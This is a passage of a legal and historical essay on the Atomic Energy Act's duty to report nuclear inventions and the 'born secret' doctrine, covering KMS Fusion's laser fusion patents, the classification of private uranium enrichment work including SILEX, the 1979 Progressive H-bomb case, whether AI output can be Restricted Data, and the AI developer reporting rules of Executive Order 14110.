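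The reporting duty probably did little to bring the work to the AEC's attention. Brueckner had dealt with the agency for more than fifteen years, knew whom to see and needed its permission to go further. He also had a commercial reason to seek patents. The patent applications were still valuable to the AEC because they gave it a written account of the inventions to review.

A scientist without Brueckner's contacts might not have known that the work was secret. The AEC recognized this problem a year later, when McCool (1970), in *Laser Classification Panel*, circulated a draft letter inviting outside experts to advise on the rules for laser fusion. The letter warned that some scientists outside the AEC's program seemed to be taking the same approaches as its weapons designers. Since the secrecy rules also bound these scientists, the AEC needed to tell them that their work might be classified.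 The government therefore had to find their work before they could understand their obligations.

### Whose ideas were they?

Brueckner and Siegel believed they were the first to think of laser fusion by compression. Brueckner said he had not known of any classified work on it at the AEC's laboratories, and that nobody had published research on the idea. His design also differed from the one John Nuckolls had been developing at the Livermore weapons laboratory since 1960. Brueckner aimed the lasers directly at the fuel pellet, while Nuckolls used them to heat a metal enclosure whose X-rays compressed the pellet.

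Brueckner also told Wellerstein that the laboratories had published no patents and that his were the first, but he misremembered. OSTI's database of government research lists an AEC patent, *Pulsed Laser-Ignited Thermonuclear Reactor*, with a lower number than any of KMS's fusion patents, so the Patent Office granted it earlier.

For the AEC, Hennessy gave Brueckner's past work with the agency as the reason for examining who owned the patent rights. Brueckner had consulted for many AEC laboratories and had sat on its standing committee on controlled fusion. The Online Archive of California's guide to his papers lists security clearance files from 1954 onward. James Tuck, a fusion physicist at Los Alamos, accused him of stealing the ideas. Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained to KMS that it might gain an economic advantage from publicly funded research.

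Livermore's work was certainly older than Brueckner's. *Laser Fusion* (Kidder 2006), a history by the Livermore physicist Ray Kidder, dates the field's first decade from 1962 to 1972. But the earlier date does not show that Brueckner copied Livermore. He could have reached the idea without knowing about Nuckolls's work and still have relied on what he knew of the hydrogen bomb. In 2008 he accepted that this knowledge had in a sense affected his early designs, and agreed with Wellerstein that that was different from stealing them.

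Under section 152, the AEC could claim the inventions only if they had come out of a contract made with the agency or for its benefit. In Fitch v. Atomic Energy Commission, the 1974 dispute over W. R. Grace's fuel spheres, the court put the burden of proving that connection on the government. By that standard, consulting on weapons in 1953 would have been a weak basis for owning a reactor patent in 1969. An AEC grant for the laser calculations would have been a much stronger basis, if Brueckner remembered the grant correctly. A Defense Department contract would have supported the AEC's claim only if the work was for the AEC's benefit.

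Livermore's secret work could also have blocked the patents altogether, because section 155 of the Act bars a patent on something already known inside the atomic energy program. The difference between the two designs therefore mattered legally. KMS eventually received patents, so the Patent Office presumably did not find the same inventions in the secret record.

Brueckner had difficulty arguing any of this because the evidence about Livermore's work was classified. Bialek writes that as late as 1975 Brueckner could not tell how much of his work the laboratories had already done. The AEC could compare the two programs, but it also ran Livermore's, which competed with KMS's.

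### Declassification and the company's lead

While KMS was negotiating, the AEC was reconsidering how much of laser fusion to keep secret. The draft letter of November 1970 asked the panel whether the rules gave independent researchers as much freedom as national security allowed. In a May 1971 paper, the Atomic Energy Commission (1971) considered a policy that would declassify much of KMS's work and most or all of what the AEC's own weapons laboratories had done in the area. It would also have lifted restraints on Moshe Lubin, a laser researcher at the University of Rochester. The panel's chairman recommended gradual declassification in a letter of May 24, described in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Final Report of the Laser Classification Panel* (1971).

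The AEC began to release the central idea before KMS could. In November 1971, the AEC official Robert Hirsch revealed in testimony to Congress that lasers could make a pellet implode, according to the August 1972 issue of *Physics Today*. Nuckolls and his colleague Lowell Wood discussed their calculations at a scientific meeting that December. Brueckner described his own work in a talk at the University of Michigan in April 1972, and Nuckolls's group published a paper in *Nature* that September.

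Scienceline describes the declassification as the government's response to Siegel's publicity and a huge blow to the company, since anyone could now develop the technology. Siegel may have hastened it, but the AEC had been reviewing its rules since 1970, partly because of other scientists. Declassification helped KMS by letting its staff talk about their work. It also gave the laboratories public credit for an idea that Brueckner had been unable to discuss, and he told Wellerstein that he had been very upset.

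### The fate of the patents

Patent disputes between KMS and the government lasted many years, according to an obituary of Brueckner on the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's website. One application, for fuel pellets, reached the courts over the Patent Office's decision to reject it under section 151(a), the ban on weapon patents, rather than over ownership.

The Act defines a weapon by its "principal purpose", and the examiner had found that such pellets were used mainly in weapons development. The Patent Office's board of appeals therefore treated a pellet as a weapon in itself. The court reversed the board in *In re Brueckner* (Miller 1980). Even if the pellet met the definition of a weapon, the ban applied only if it was useful *solely* in a weapon, and nobody disputed that it had other uses.

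DOE supported Brueckner's reading of the law. It argued that the board had in effect replaced "useful solely" with "principal purpose", although Congress had meant inventions with both weapons and peaceful uses to be patentable for their peaceful ones. If the board had won, people with similar inventions would still have had to report them, but without the prospect of a patent as a reason to do so.

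The case probably concerned Brueckner's patent *Fuel Pellets for Controlled Nuclear Fusion*. He applied for it on July 13, 1970, and the Patent Office granted it on October 27, 1981, more than eleven years later. A second patent, on a method for the controlled release of thermonuclear energy, went to KMS Fusion on August 26, 1986, according to the patent database Trea. If its application was one of the nine from November 1969, approval took almost seventeen years.

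Patents then ran for seventeen years from the date of grant, so the delay did not shorten the company's protection. But it left KMS without a patent to enforce while it was raising money. Brueckner earned nothing from the patents, which belonged to KMS. Wellerstein thinks only about half a dozen were ever granted.

### What disclosure cost and gained

Brueckner told Wellerstein that the AEC had delayed the work by only a few months. The company as a whole seems to have waited longer, since more than a year passed between the 1969 order and the 1971 contract. The restrictions still applied to Brueckner when he returned to his university in 1974. At first he had to write out his seminars in advance so that an FBI agent could follow along and check that he kept to the script.

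In return, he and KMS gained the right to run experiments that would otherwise have been illegal, along with an early filing date for their patents. On May 1, 1974, KMS Fusion produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, evidence that some of the fuel had fused. Siegel had funded this privately, and he now asked the AEC for support. According to *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (Staats, 1978), a report to Congress, the first contract, in February 1975, was worth $350,000, and by February 1978 the company had received about $22 million in federal funds.

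The original plan failed despite the money. Siegel died after having a stroke in March 1975 while asking the Joint Committee for more support. Brueckner had already left because the pellets were not igniting as his calculations had predicted. He later said that the company had underestimated the laser energy it needed by a factor of a thousand, a problem that earlier permission from the AEC would not have solved. By 1978 DOE had assigned the national laboratories to show that laser fusion could work, and KMS Fusion mainly made fuel pellets and ran supporting experiments.

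## Private uranium enrichment: gas centrifuges and the SILEX laser process

KMS Fusion could tell the AEC that it was working toward a power reactor. Private companies that tried to enrich uranium had a weaker case, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Around 1967 the AEC moved to end private work on enrichment by gas centrifuge. In 2001 DOE classified parts of SILEX, a laser enrichment process, although a private company had developed it.

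### Why the AEC worried about centrifuges

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins very fast and separates uranium isotopes by their small difference in weight. The AEC's plants used gaseous diffusion, which needs huge buildings and a lot of electricity. A centrifuge plant could be much smaller and therefore easier for a government to hide.

By the early 1960s, senior AEC officials and contractors expected that a determined country could build a centrifuge plant in secret, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. They also feared that "unfriendly" countries such as China would acquire the machines unless the United States and its allies imposed classification and export controls.

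In 1954, the US government had stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil (National Security Archive, 2015), although those machines would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. John McCone, who chaired the AEC at the end of the decade, at first doubted that the agency should classify the centrifuge, but later strongly supported the diplomatic effort.

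American secrecy alone would have achieved little, because European engineers were also working on gas centrifuges and the Atomic Energy Act did not bind them. In 1960 the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany informally agreed to control information about the technology, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

### Private centrifuges in the 1960s

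Several American companies developed gas centrifuges in the 1960s with their own money. They were subject to the same secrecy rules as the AEC's contractors, so a company could be unable to publish its results or offer them to a foreign buyer even if it had paid for all the work.

Companies that wanted to see the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) secret results had to apply for access under part 25 of its regulations. Under an undated amendment, all applications concerning isotope separation went to the Oak Ridge Operations Office, while other applicants dealt with their regional office. Oak Ridge oversaw the AEC's enrichment work, so its staff could judge what an applicant was trying to do.

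The AEC probably learned more about private centrifuge work from these applications than from reports under section 151(c). A company applies for access before it has invented anything, whereas an inventor's report can come months after the invention. To learn of a company that relied entirely on its own ideas, the AEC still depended on the reporting duty, the Patent Office or word of mouth in a small industry. It is unclear which of these first alerted the agency to each company.

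The most likely reason the AEC moved against private work around 1967 is that it feared centrifuges would spread. Each additional company meant more engineers who knew how to build the machine and more places from which drawings could leak. It would also have been awkward to ask European governments to restrain their companies while American ones carried on. The AEC had a commercial interest too, since it ran all the country's enrichment plants and a successful private centrifuge would have competed with them.

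The reporting duty could bring an invention to the AEC's attention, but it gave the agency no power to stop anyone. To act on the invention, the agency needed its authority over Restricted Data or over licenses.

By August 1974 the AEC accepted private uranium enrichment within a system in which it knew who held the information, and it was negotiating with companies that might enter the business. According to an Atomic Energy Commission (1974) record, an official named LeGassie said that a private enricher using the agency's technology under part 25 would pay a royalty of 3 percent of its revenue from that technology. If a company decided not to build a plant, and the government used the company's patents and technical data to expand its own capacity, LeGassie thought the government should pay the company a reasonable royalty.

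### When a new method becomes secret

Diffusion and centrifuges were established methods, but the AEC also had to decide what to do about scientists looking for new ones. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes Restricted Data as secret "from the moment of its origination". Applied strictly, this definition would cover even a university chemist's first, unpromising experiment on separating uranium isotopes.

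The AEC relaxed the rule for such research in notices published in 1967 and 1972, according to Quist, quoted in Cliffipedia's online encyclopedia article *Born secret*. Scientists could then work openly on any method other than gaseous diffusion or the gas centrifuge until it showed "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of special nuclear material, at which point the information became classified.

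A private scientist may not be able to tell when that point has come. A practical quantity for a weapons program is much smaller than one for the power industry, and an outsider may not know how much material a weapon needs. The 1972 notice dealt with this by tying reporting to an event the scientist would recognize. According to Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, it instructed "any person" working on isotope separation to notify the AEC once they had demonstrated a separation process, so the agency could give "appropriate classification and reporting guidance".

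The notice's reporting rule is better than section 151(c) in two respects. Laboratory records can settle whether a process has separated isotopes, while the date on which an inventor had reason to believe a method was useful is easy to dispute. The notice also promised the scientist an answer, which section 151(c) does not. But the notice's duty to report began later. A chemist who realized on paper that a method would be useful for enrichment might owe a report under section 151(c) long before demonstrating anything.

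### SILEX

Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing its laser process in 1992. The name stands for Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation. In 1996 the company sold the rights to evaluate and develop the process to USEC, the corporation that had taken over the US government's enrichment business.

The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) confirms that the Secretary of Energy classified some of this privately generated work as Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. A department official signed the notice on June 19, 2001, and it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, a week later. It describes the classified part only as "certain elements" of the process and gives no reason for the decision.

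Secrecy News once reported that this was the first such finding, a claim DOE did not make, and then published a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed DOE's Office of Classification, told the newsletter that he knew of at least one other case, involving a technology like AVLIS, another laser enrichment method. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, recalled that the government had considered some of KMS Fusion's work classified long before SILEX.

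SILEX may still be the first case that DOE announced under a formal rule. The notice cites a section of the regulation that DOE first issued in 1997, and neither official's example came with a published finding. Outsiders cannot count cases that have no published finding. Weston-Dawkes said DOE had a long history of approaching people in the private sector whose work needed a classification review, so it may have handled many other cases by talking to the people involved.

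It is also debatable how private SILEX was. USEC was still government-owned when it bought the rights in 1996 and was not privatized until 1998. DOE did not say when the classified information was created, so some of it could date from when a government corporation was paying for the work.

DOE probably did not learn of the SILEX process through Section 151(c). American courts would be unlikely to apply the reporting duty to an Australian company's work in Australia, and USEC had bought the invention rather than made it. DOE had easier ways to learn about it, since most of USEC's business depended on the government and the United States and Australia signed an agreement to cooperate on SILEX in 1999. The agreement also mattered for secrecy, because an American classification decision does not by itself bind a company in Sydney.

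The project continued after the decision. General Electric later took a license to the process, and in 2012 the NRC licensed General Electric's joint venture to build a laser enrichment plant in North Carolina, but the venture never built it. Like KMS, the companies could continue the work if they accepted government security requirements.

### How DOE decides on private information

Under the rule behind the SILEX notice, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could make decisions on private information, as is still the case under DOE's present regulation, part 1045. *Privately generated restricted data* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) also required DOE to publish a notice that protected both national security and the private party's interests. DOE kept that requirement when it rewrote the regulation (Department of Energy, 2018).

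This power is unusual. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) quotes President Carter's order on ordinary national security secrets, which barred officials from classifying the product of private research that revealed no classified information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The present order likewise covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Unlike the inventor of an enrichment process, the inventor of a new radar is therefore free of the classification system unless the government acquires an interest in the invention or imposes a secrecy order on a patent application.

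Quist writes that the government has no power to determine that information is Restricted Data, only to declassify it, because any information that fits the Act's definition is Restricted Data automatically. This makes DOE's wording puzzling, since the Secretary announced a decision "to classify" SILEX. DOE could answer that the Secretary was confirming a status the information already had. If so, the two companies had been handling Restricted Data before 2001 without an official ruling on its status.

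#### Asking for a ruling

Current federal regulations apply to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data, even people who have never held a security clearance. Anyone who generates or possesses a document that might contain Restricted Data and wants to publish it must first have it reviewed by DOE's Office of Classification or another authorized DOE official. Until then, they must protect the document at the highest classification level that might apply.

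Anyone can also send a question about the rules to the director of the office, who tries to answer within sixty days. The regulation gives a postal address for these questions. It requires people with access to Restricted Data to use secure means when they propose declassifying something, but it does not explain how an uncleared inventor should submit a possible secret. A sensible inventor would describe the subject in general terms and ask how to deliver the rest.

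When officials cannot find guidance on a document and their agency forwards it, the director has thirty days to say whether existing guidance covers it and ninety days to announce a new decision. The Secretary has no deadline for deciding on private information, so an inventor could wait indefinitely.

#### What DOE must consider

To classify new information, the director must find that it meets the definition of Restricted Data and that its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director weighs the danger from adversaries and terrorists, the effect on foreign relations, and whether publication would save a government program money. The regulation does not repeat this test for the Secretary, but it would be strange if private information were treated less carefully than the government's own.

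Officials may not classify information to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The ban on restraining competition matters most for private enrichment. Centrifuge companies in the 1960s could have used a rule like this to argue against classification, although the AEC could have replied that it was worried about proliferation.

Enrichment is one of the areas where the regulation presumes that details of critical steps are Restricted Data, but an inventor can still argue that a particular idea is harmless or already well known.

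#### After a ruling

An inventor who loses can, like anyone else, propose declassification in writing, with or without giving reasons. DOE considers such proposals continuously. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the physicist R. Scott Kemp independently studied the history of American centrifuge programs and released his findings with DOE's approval, which helped lead to the declassification of old centrifuge data.

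People with access to Restricted Data can also bring a formal challenge. They are due a first response within sixty days and can appeal. It is unclear whether an inventor whose only access is to their own ideas can bring such a challenge. The regulation provides no payment for a lost market. An inventor who ignored section 151(c) would also have already forfeited any claim to an award by the time the ruling arrived.

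In May 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) issued a rule that would have let part 1045 lapse after five years. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), DOE withdrew the rule on July 9, before it took effect, because of adverse comments, but an identical proposal was still pending. If part 1045 expired, so would its requirements for a decision by the Secretary and a public notice.

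### Useful inventions and secret information

Section 151(c) concerns whether an invention is useful, and part 1045 concerns whether information needs to be secret. Many useful inventions don't need to be secret, and some information needs to be secret even though no invention is involved. For example, a researcher who deduces from public records where the military keeps certain weapons may have produced Restricted Data.

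| | Section 151(c) | Part 1045, private information |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Useful for producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy | Within the definition of Restricted Data, and risky to release |
| Who applies it | The inventor, who must decide whether to report | DOE, with the final decision reserved to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary |
| What the private person does | Sends a complete description or files a patent application | Protects the material and gets it reviewed before release |
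| Time limit | 180 days from knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is useful | Before publication |
| Publicity | DOE keeps the report confidential | DOE publishes a notice if it classifies the information |

Section 151(c) and Part 1045 can both apply to a new enrichment process. Suppose a physicist working alone discovers one on January 14, 2027, and immediately sees what it is for. Under section 151(c), she has until July 13 to report it. She has agreed to speak at a conference on April 8. Section 151(c) would not stop her from presenting the process in April and reporting it in July, but Part 1045 requires her to have DOE review her slides before she speaks if they might contain Restricted Data.

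Suppose an inventor sends DOE slides about her enrichment process in February, and the Secretary classifies the process in May. She still has to file a report in July, because section 151(c) excuses only people who describe the invention in a patent application. She could avoid the separate filing by submitting a complete description in February and stating that it is also her report under section 151(c).

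A private inventor has less to fear from ignoring part 1045 than its wording suggests. Most of its sanctions are administrative, such as reprimand or dismissal, and don't affect someone who doesn't work for the government or its contractors. The serious penalties come from the Atomic Energy Act, which makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that the disclosure will injure it or help a foreign nation.

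### When an AI system produces the information

Neither DOE nor the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency within it that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, seems to have stated publicly whether the output of an AI system can be Restricted Data. Part 1045 does not mention AI.

The statutory definition seems to cover information generated by AI. It includes "all data" on weapon design and the production of special nuclear material and doesn't mention an author, and Quist's reading allows no exception based on the data's source. A workable new enrichment method from a chatbot would therefore be as secret as the same method in a scientist's notebook.

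The part of the regulation on private information is harder to apply to AI output. It refers in one place to information generated by "private entities" and in another to "persons in the United States". Its definition of a person includes individuals, companies and governments, but not software. DOE would probably treat the output as the work of whoever used or ran the system. That would also preserve the safeguard that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify it, which might not apply if nobody had generated the output.

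Even then, DOE might have reasons not to classify the answer. If a publicly available system gives it to anyone who asks, the information may be so easy to obtain that classifying it would look foolish, which is one of the regulation's grounds for the director to hesitate. Many answers would also be wrong and so of no help in building a weapon, but officials may be unable to tell the company that an answer is wrong. The regulation forbids people with access to Restricted Data to confirm the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature, and the same caution would make it hard for them to discuss a published answer.

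Who would have to act depends on which rule applies. The requirement for review before publication applies to anyone who "generates or possesses" the material, so it could cover both a user who saved the answer and a developer that kept a record of the conversation. If one of them intends to publish, it doesn't matter which of them was the author.

Section 151(c) is harder to apply because only a person who "has made" the invention must report it. If an engineer uses an AI system to refine her own idea, she is the obvious person to report it. If the system produces the whole idea from a vague request, it is unclear whether anyone made it. In Thaler v. Vidal (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a human can be an inventor under patent law, but section 151(c) refers to any "person", which includes a company. DOE could therefore argue that the system's developer made the invention by running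 the system, much as a company makes what its machines produce.

The developer would still owe a report only if it had reason to believe that the invention was useful in nuclear work. If no employee read the conversation, the developer would have a strong defense. The defense would be weaker if the company's monitoring software had flagged the conversation as nuclear and an employee had ignored the warning. A user with no training in physics might also have no reason to recognize the answer's importance. In that case, neither the user nor the developer would owe a report, and DOE would not learn of the invention.

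## The Progressive case: a weapon article written from open sources

In February 1979 DOE received a draft magazine article in which a freelance journalist explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors of *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, wanted DOE to check its accuracy. The journalist had not filed an invention report or applied for a patent, and the government never claimed that he had seen secret documents. DOE took the editors to court and won an order against publication, but dropped the case six months later when a newspaper printed much the same information.

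### How the draft reached DOE

In 1978 The Progressive's editor, Erwin Knoll, and managing editor, Samuel Day, commissioned Howard Morland, a journalist who covered energy and nuclear weapons, to write about the secrecy around American weapons production. Morland did his own research, and at his request Representative Ronald Dellums sent DOE a list of questions about plutonium. By the end of February 1979 Morland had finished "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It."

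According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), a copy of the article arrived at DOE's offices in Germantown, Maryland, on February 27 with a letter from Day. He wrote that the article contained technical information on the design and manufacture of hydrogen weapons, and asked the department to verify it. DOE's director of classification and its assistant secretary for defense programs, Duane Sewell, read the article and decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data.

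On March 1 DOE's general counsel called the editors and asked them not to publish. Sewell met them the next day and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish the article unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued on March 8, nine days after the draft arrived.

DOE could act this quickly only because the editors wanted confirmation. Less careful editors would have published without it, and DOE would have seen the article only after it was public.

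In 1950 the AEC had objected to an earlier magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, written by the physicist Hans Bethe for *Scientific American*. The magazine reluctantly changed the article and burned 3,000 printed copies. Because it complied, no court had to decide whether the AEC could have forced the change.

### Why the judge stopped publication

Judge Robert Warren of Milwaukee took the case after the judge in Madison stepped aside. He barred publication temporarily on March 9 and heard full argument on March 26. The defendants argued that any diligent person could find the information in public sources. Bethe, now a witness for the government, swore that the public literature did not contain the article's design concepts.

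Warren accepted that some of the information was public, but he concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that he could not find elsewhere. He also gave weight to the skill involved in choosing relevant facts and guessing correctly, citing the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

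The judge feared that the article would save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. He did not think it would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since building one takes a large industry and many skilled people. About twenty-six years after the first American test, only five countries had the weapon. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had left an apparently elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction, and that no other physicist had noticed for about a year.

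American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, violates the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. In Near v. Minnesota (1931) the Supreme Court suggested a narrow exception for information such as troop movements in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought that technical information about the hydrogen bomb resembled troop movements more than history. He could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which allows courts to prevent illegal disclosures of Restricted Data. The government had no such statute to rely on in 1971.

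Warren compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would drastically infringe its rights, but the error could be corrected later. If he wrongly allowed publication, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." This comparison depends on how bad the worst outcome would be and takes little account of how likely it was. By Warren's own account, any harm would come only after another government had spent years on an industrial program, so his finding that the damage would be "immediate" is hard to accept.

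The judge was reluctant to rule. He proposed that two weapons scientists, two representatives of the media and a respected lawyer try to mediate, and gave both sides until two o'clock that afternoon to agree. When they did not both agree, he issued the injunction.

The lawsuit also gave Day the verification he had asked for. In a public affidavit supporting the government's case, Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore that the article correctly described, in general, the basic principles of the weapon. When the House Committee on Government Operations examined the case in 1980, one question it listed as unanswered was why officials had abandoned their usual practice of not commenting on such articles.

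### Publication elsewhere

The injunction bound the magazine, its staff and its agents, but not other people who worked out the same information. On August 27 Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent a letter about weapon design to three members of Congress and several newspapers. It disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data as Morland's article. DOE tried to warn every recipient. On September 15 the Justice Department obtained an order against *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print the letter. The next day the letter appeared in *The Madison Press Connection*, which DOE did not know had received it.

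On September 17 the government announced that it would stop trying to suppress the information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 in a bare order, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

The Justice Department considered criminal charges for another year. According to the House Committee, the parties settled in September 1980. Warren announced that the government would not prosecute anyone, and the defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000.

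DOE nevertheless told the committee that the Act had been an effective legal mechanism, because judges had enforced it in Wisconsin and California. Representative Paul McCloskey answered that the Act "didn't work", since the information had come out. If the purpose was to keep the weapon's design secret, McCloskey was right.

### Could the reporting duty have applied?

Section 151(c) requires anyone who has made an "invention or discovery" with a nuclear use to report it. A weapon design plainly has such a use, but it is less clear whether Morland had invented or discovered anything.

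Morland had set out to learn how an existing weapon worked. In ordinary speech, a reporter who finds out how a company makes its product has not invented the product. Patent law likewise does not treat someone who learns of an invention from another person as its inventor. The word "discovery" does not necessarily extend the duty to such reporting, since the patent statute defines "invention" as "invention or discovery". In the U.S. Code (2010), section 151 also uses both words for things that someone might try to patent. Morland had not built anything either, and having an idea may not be enough to create the duty.

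There is also a reasonable case that the duty did apply. The duty probably covers things the government already knows in secret, so DOE's knowledge of the design would not have excused Morland. People can "make" discoveries without building anything. Warren found that Morland had supplied some of the essential concepts by skill or correct guesswork, which sounds closer to discovery than to copying. A court would probably have to separate what Morland collected from what he deduced, and only the deductions could plausibly count. Even then, it would be hard to call an explanation of somebody else's weapon his invention.

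The government does not seem to have argued the point. Warren based his decision on the definition of Restricted Data, the ban on disclosing it and the power to issue injunctions, and never mentioned the reporting duty. The House Committee's report described the duty in a passage about patents that did not connect it with Morland. Part of the court file was still secret then, so the government could have raised the argument in a sealed brief, but that is unlikely.

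Section 151(c) would have done little for the government anyway, mainly because it does not forbid publication. A judge enforcing it could have ordered Morland to file a report, but DOE had already read his draft. The section gave him 180 days to report. If he first understood the weapon on February 28, 1979, he had until August 27. Even if he had understood it as early as August 31, 1978, the draft reached DOE on the 180th day. DOE could have objected that Day had sent the draft, and had sent it for fact-checking, but it could hardly have claimed that it had no description of the weapon.

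### The free speech objection

The magazine's lawyers challenged the idea that information can be secret from birth, no matter who thinks of it. They argued that Congress had prohibited far more speech than necessary, since the ban covered even publicly available information if officials had not released it. They added that ordinary citizens had no fair way of knowing what officials had released.

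They also relied on United States v. Heine (1945), in which an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry. He had compiled them from magazines, technical catalogs and conversations. The court reasoned that anyone willing to find and sort the material could lawfully have obtained it.

The government replied that the source of the information made no difference. In a footnote to one brief, it conceded that some of the secret material might be Morland's "original work product", but argued that Congress had made such information secret from the start so that officials could judge its importance before it spread. James Goodale, writing in the New York Law Journal, read this passage as explaining the government's "born classified" theory. The government also argued that facts that are already public can become dangerous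 when someone combines them.

It supported that argument with Lesar v. Department of Justice (1978), in which a researcher sought names that had been deleted from files on the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. The judge held that an expert's ability to work out the names did not make them public. But that case concerned what the government must release from its own files. Morland wanted to publish his own conclusions, so his case was closer to Heine's, although Heine's reports did not describe a hydrogen bomb.

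The government's strongest point was that Congress had passed a law on the subject. Several justices in the Pentagon Papers case had stressed that there was no such law in that case. The magazine answered that the Act prohibits people from communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data and does not mention publishing. Warren held that those terms covered publishing in a magazine. He added that he could have issued the injunction even without the statute.

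Government lawyers had doubted that Congress meant to control private ideas. Richard Hewlett, DOE's chief historian, traced these doubts in a study for the House Committee. In 1947 the Attorney General saw "considerable indication" that the law covered private work, but suggested adding the words "whatever the source of origin" to remove doubt. Congress did not add them. In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, told the AEC that he would have expected Congress to state such a drastic power expressly. The AEC spent several years drafting a regulation on "Private Restricted Data" but never adopted it.

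Hewlett's study also contains some evidence for the government. In 1946 the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, warned the senators drafting the law that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on military information that private persons had discovered. The senators knew of this gap when they wrote "all data" into the definition of Restricted Data. That makes the government's reading of the statute plausible, but does not settle whether the First Amendment allows the law to be applied that way.

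No appeals court has decided that question in this case. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for judges ruling on classification. The House Committee thought the opinion's value as precedent was unclear because no higher court had reviewed it. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow a trial court's decision.

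A duty to report is easier to defend against a First Amendment objection than a ban on publication, because it leaves people free to speak. But if DOE applied section 151(c) to journalists, they might have to give the government unpublished work, and they would surely object to that on First Amendment grounds too.

### Writers, students and hobbyists

Congress put section 151 in a chapter on patents and inventions, where the people involved in the Progressive case had no reason to look. Morland wanted readers, Hansen wrote to politicians and newspapers, and neither was trying to own or sell a weapon. The government's classification officials and general lawyers handled the matter as a question of secrecy.

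In its report, the House Committee treated clearance and invention reporting as separate subjects. After hearing DOE's witnesses, it concluded that private citizens who think they may possess Restricted Data cannot be required to submit it for clearance. On the next page it described the duty to report nuclear inventions. It did not discuss private citizens whose inventions consist of Restricted Data, to whom both statements would apply. DOE's current rule on private information does require a review before publication, but a writer has to know about that rule as well.

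A student who deduces from published papers how a secret part of an enrichment plant must work, and explains it in an essay, may well have made a discovery that she must report. She would probably think of it as coursework, and her university's patent office would see nothing to license. Morland's editors had a professional reason to contact DOE, since they wanted to print an accurate article, but a student or hobbyist who posts an explanation online may have no such reason.

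One case cannot show how often such people work out something important, or how many would report it if they knew about the duty. But DOE could make the duty easier to recognize by notifying writers and students that working out a secret design may count as a discovery, even if they never build it or try to patent it. The AEC issued a similar notice in 1972 to people working on isotope separation.

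## Federal attempts to make AI developers report, 2023 to 2026

President Biden created the first federal reporting duty for AI developers by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. Congress, by contrast, wrote the duty to report nuclear inventions into a statute. Members of Congress have since introduced several bills that would make AI developers report to the government or open their models to official testing. None had become law by the start of December 2026.

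### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so (Federal Register, 2023). A foundation model is an AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. The order counted one as dual-use if it performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or if someone could easily modify it to do so.

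A developer may not know what a model can do until training is over, so the order used the size of the training run as a temporary substitute for the model's abilities. Training uses an enormous number of arithmetic operations to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because the drafters thought a fairly small model of this kind could help someone design a pathogen.

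The companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, the results had to include any tests on four subjects: helping people obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Companies had to report tests they had already run but did not have to run new ones.

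Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report, even if they trained no models. At that speed a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days, although real training runs are slower. Owners had to give each cluster's location and computing power, which let the department see who was able to train a large model. The AEC could similarly see which laboratories had obtained fissionable material from it.

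The order also required the department to propose rules that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. This duty would have fallen on the supplier of computing power, whereas section 151(c) of the Atomic Energy Act binds only the person who made the invention.

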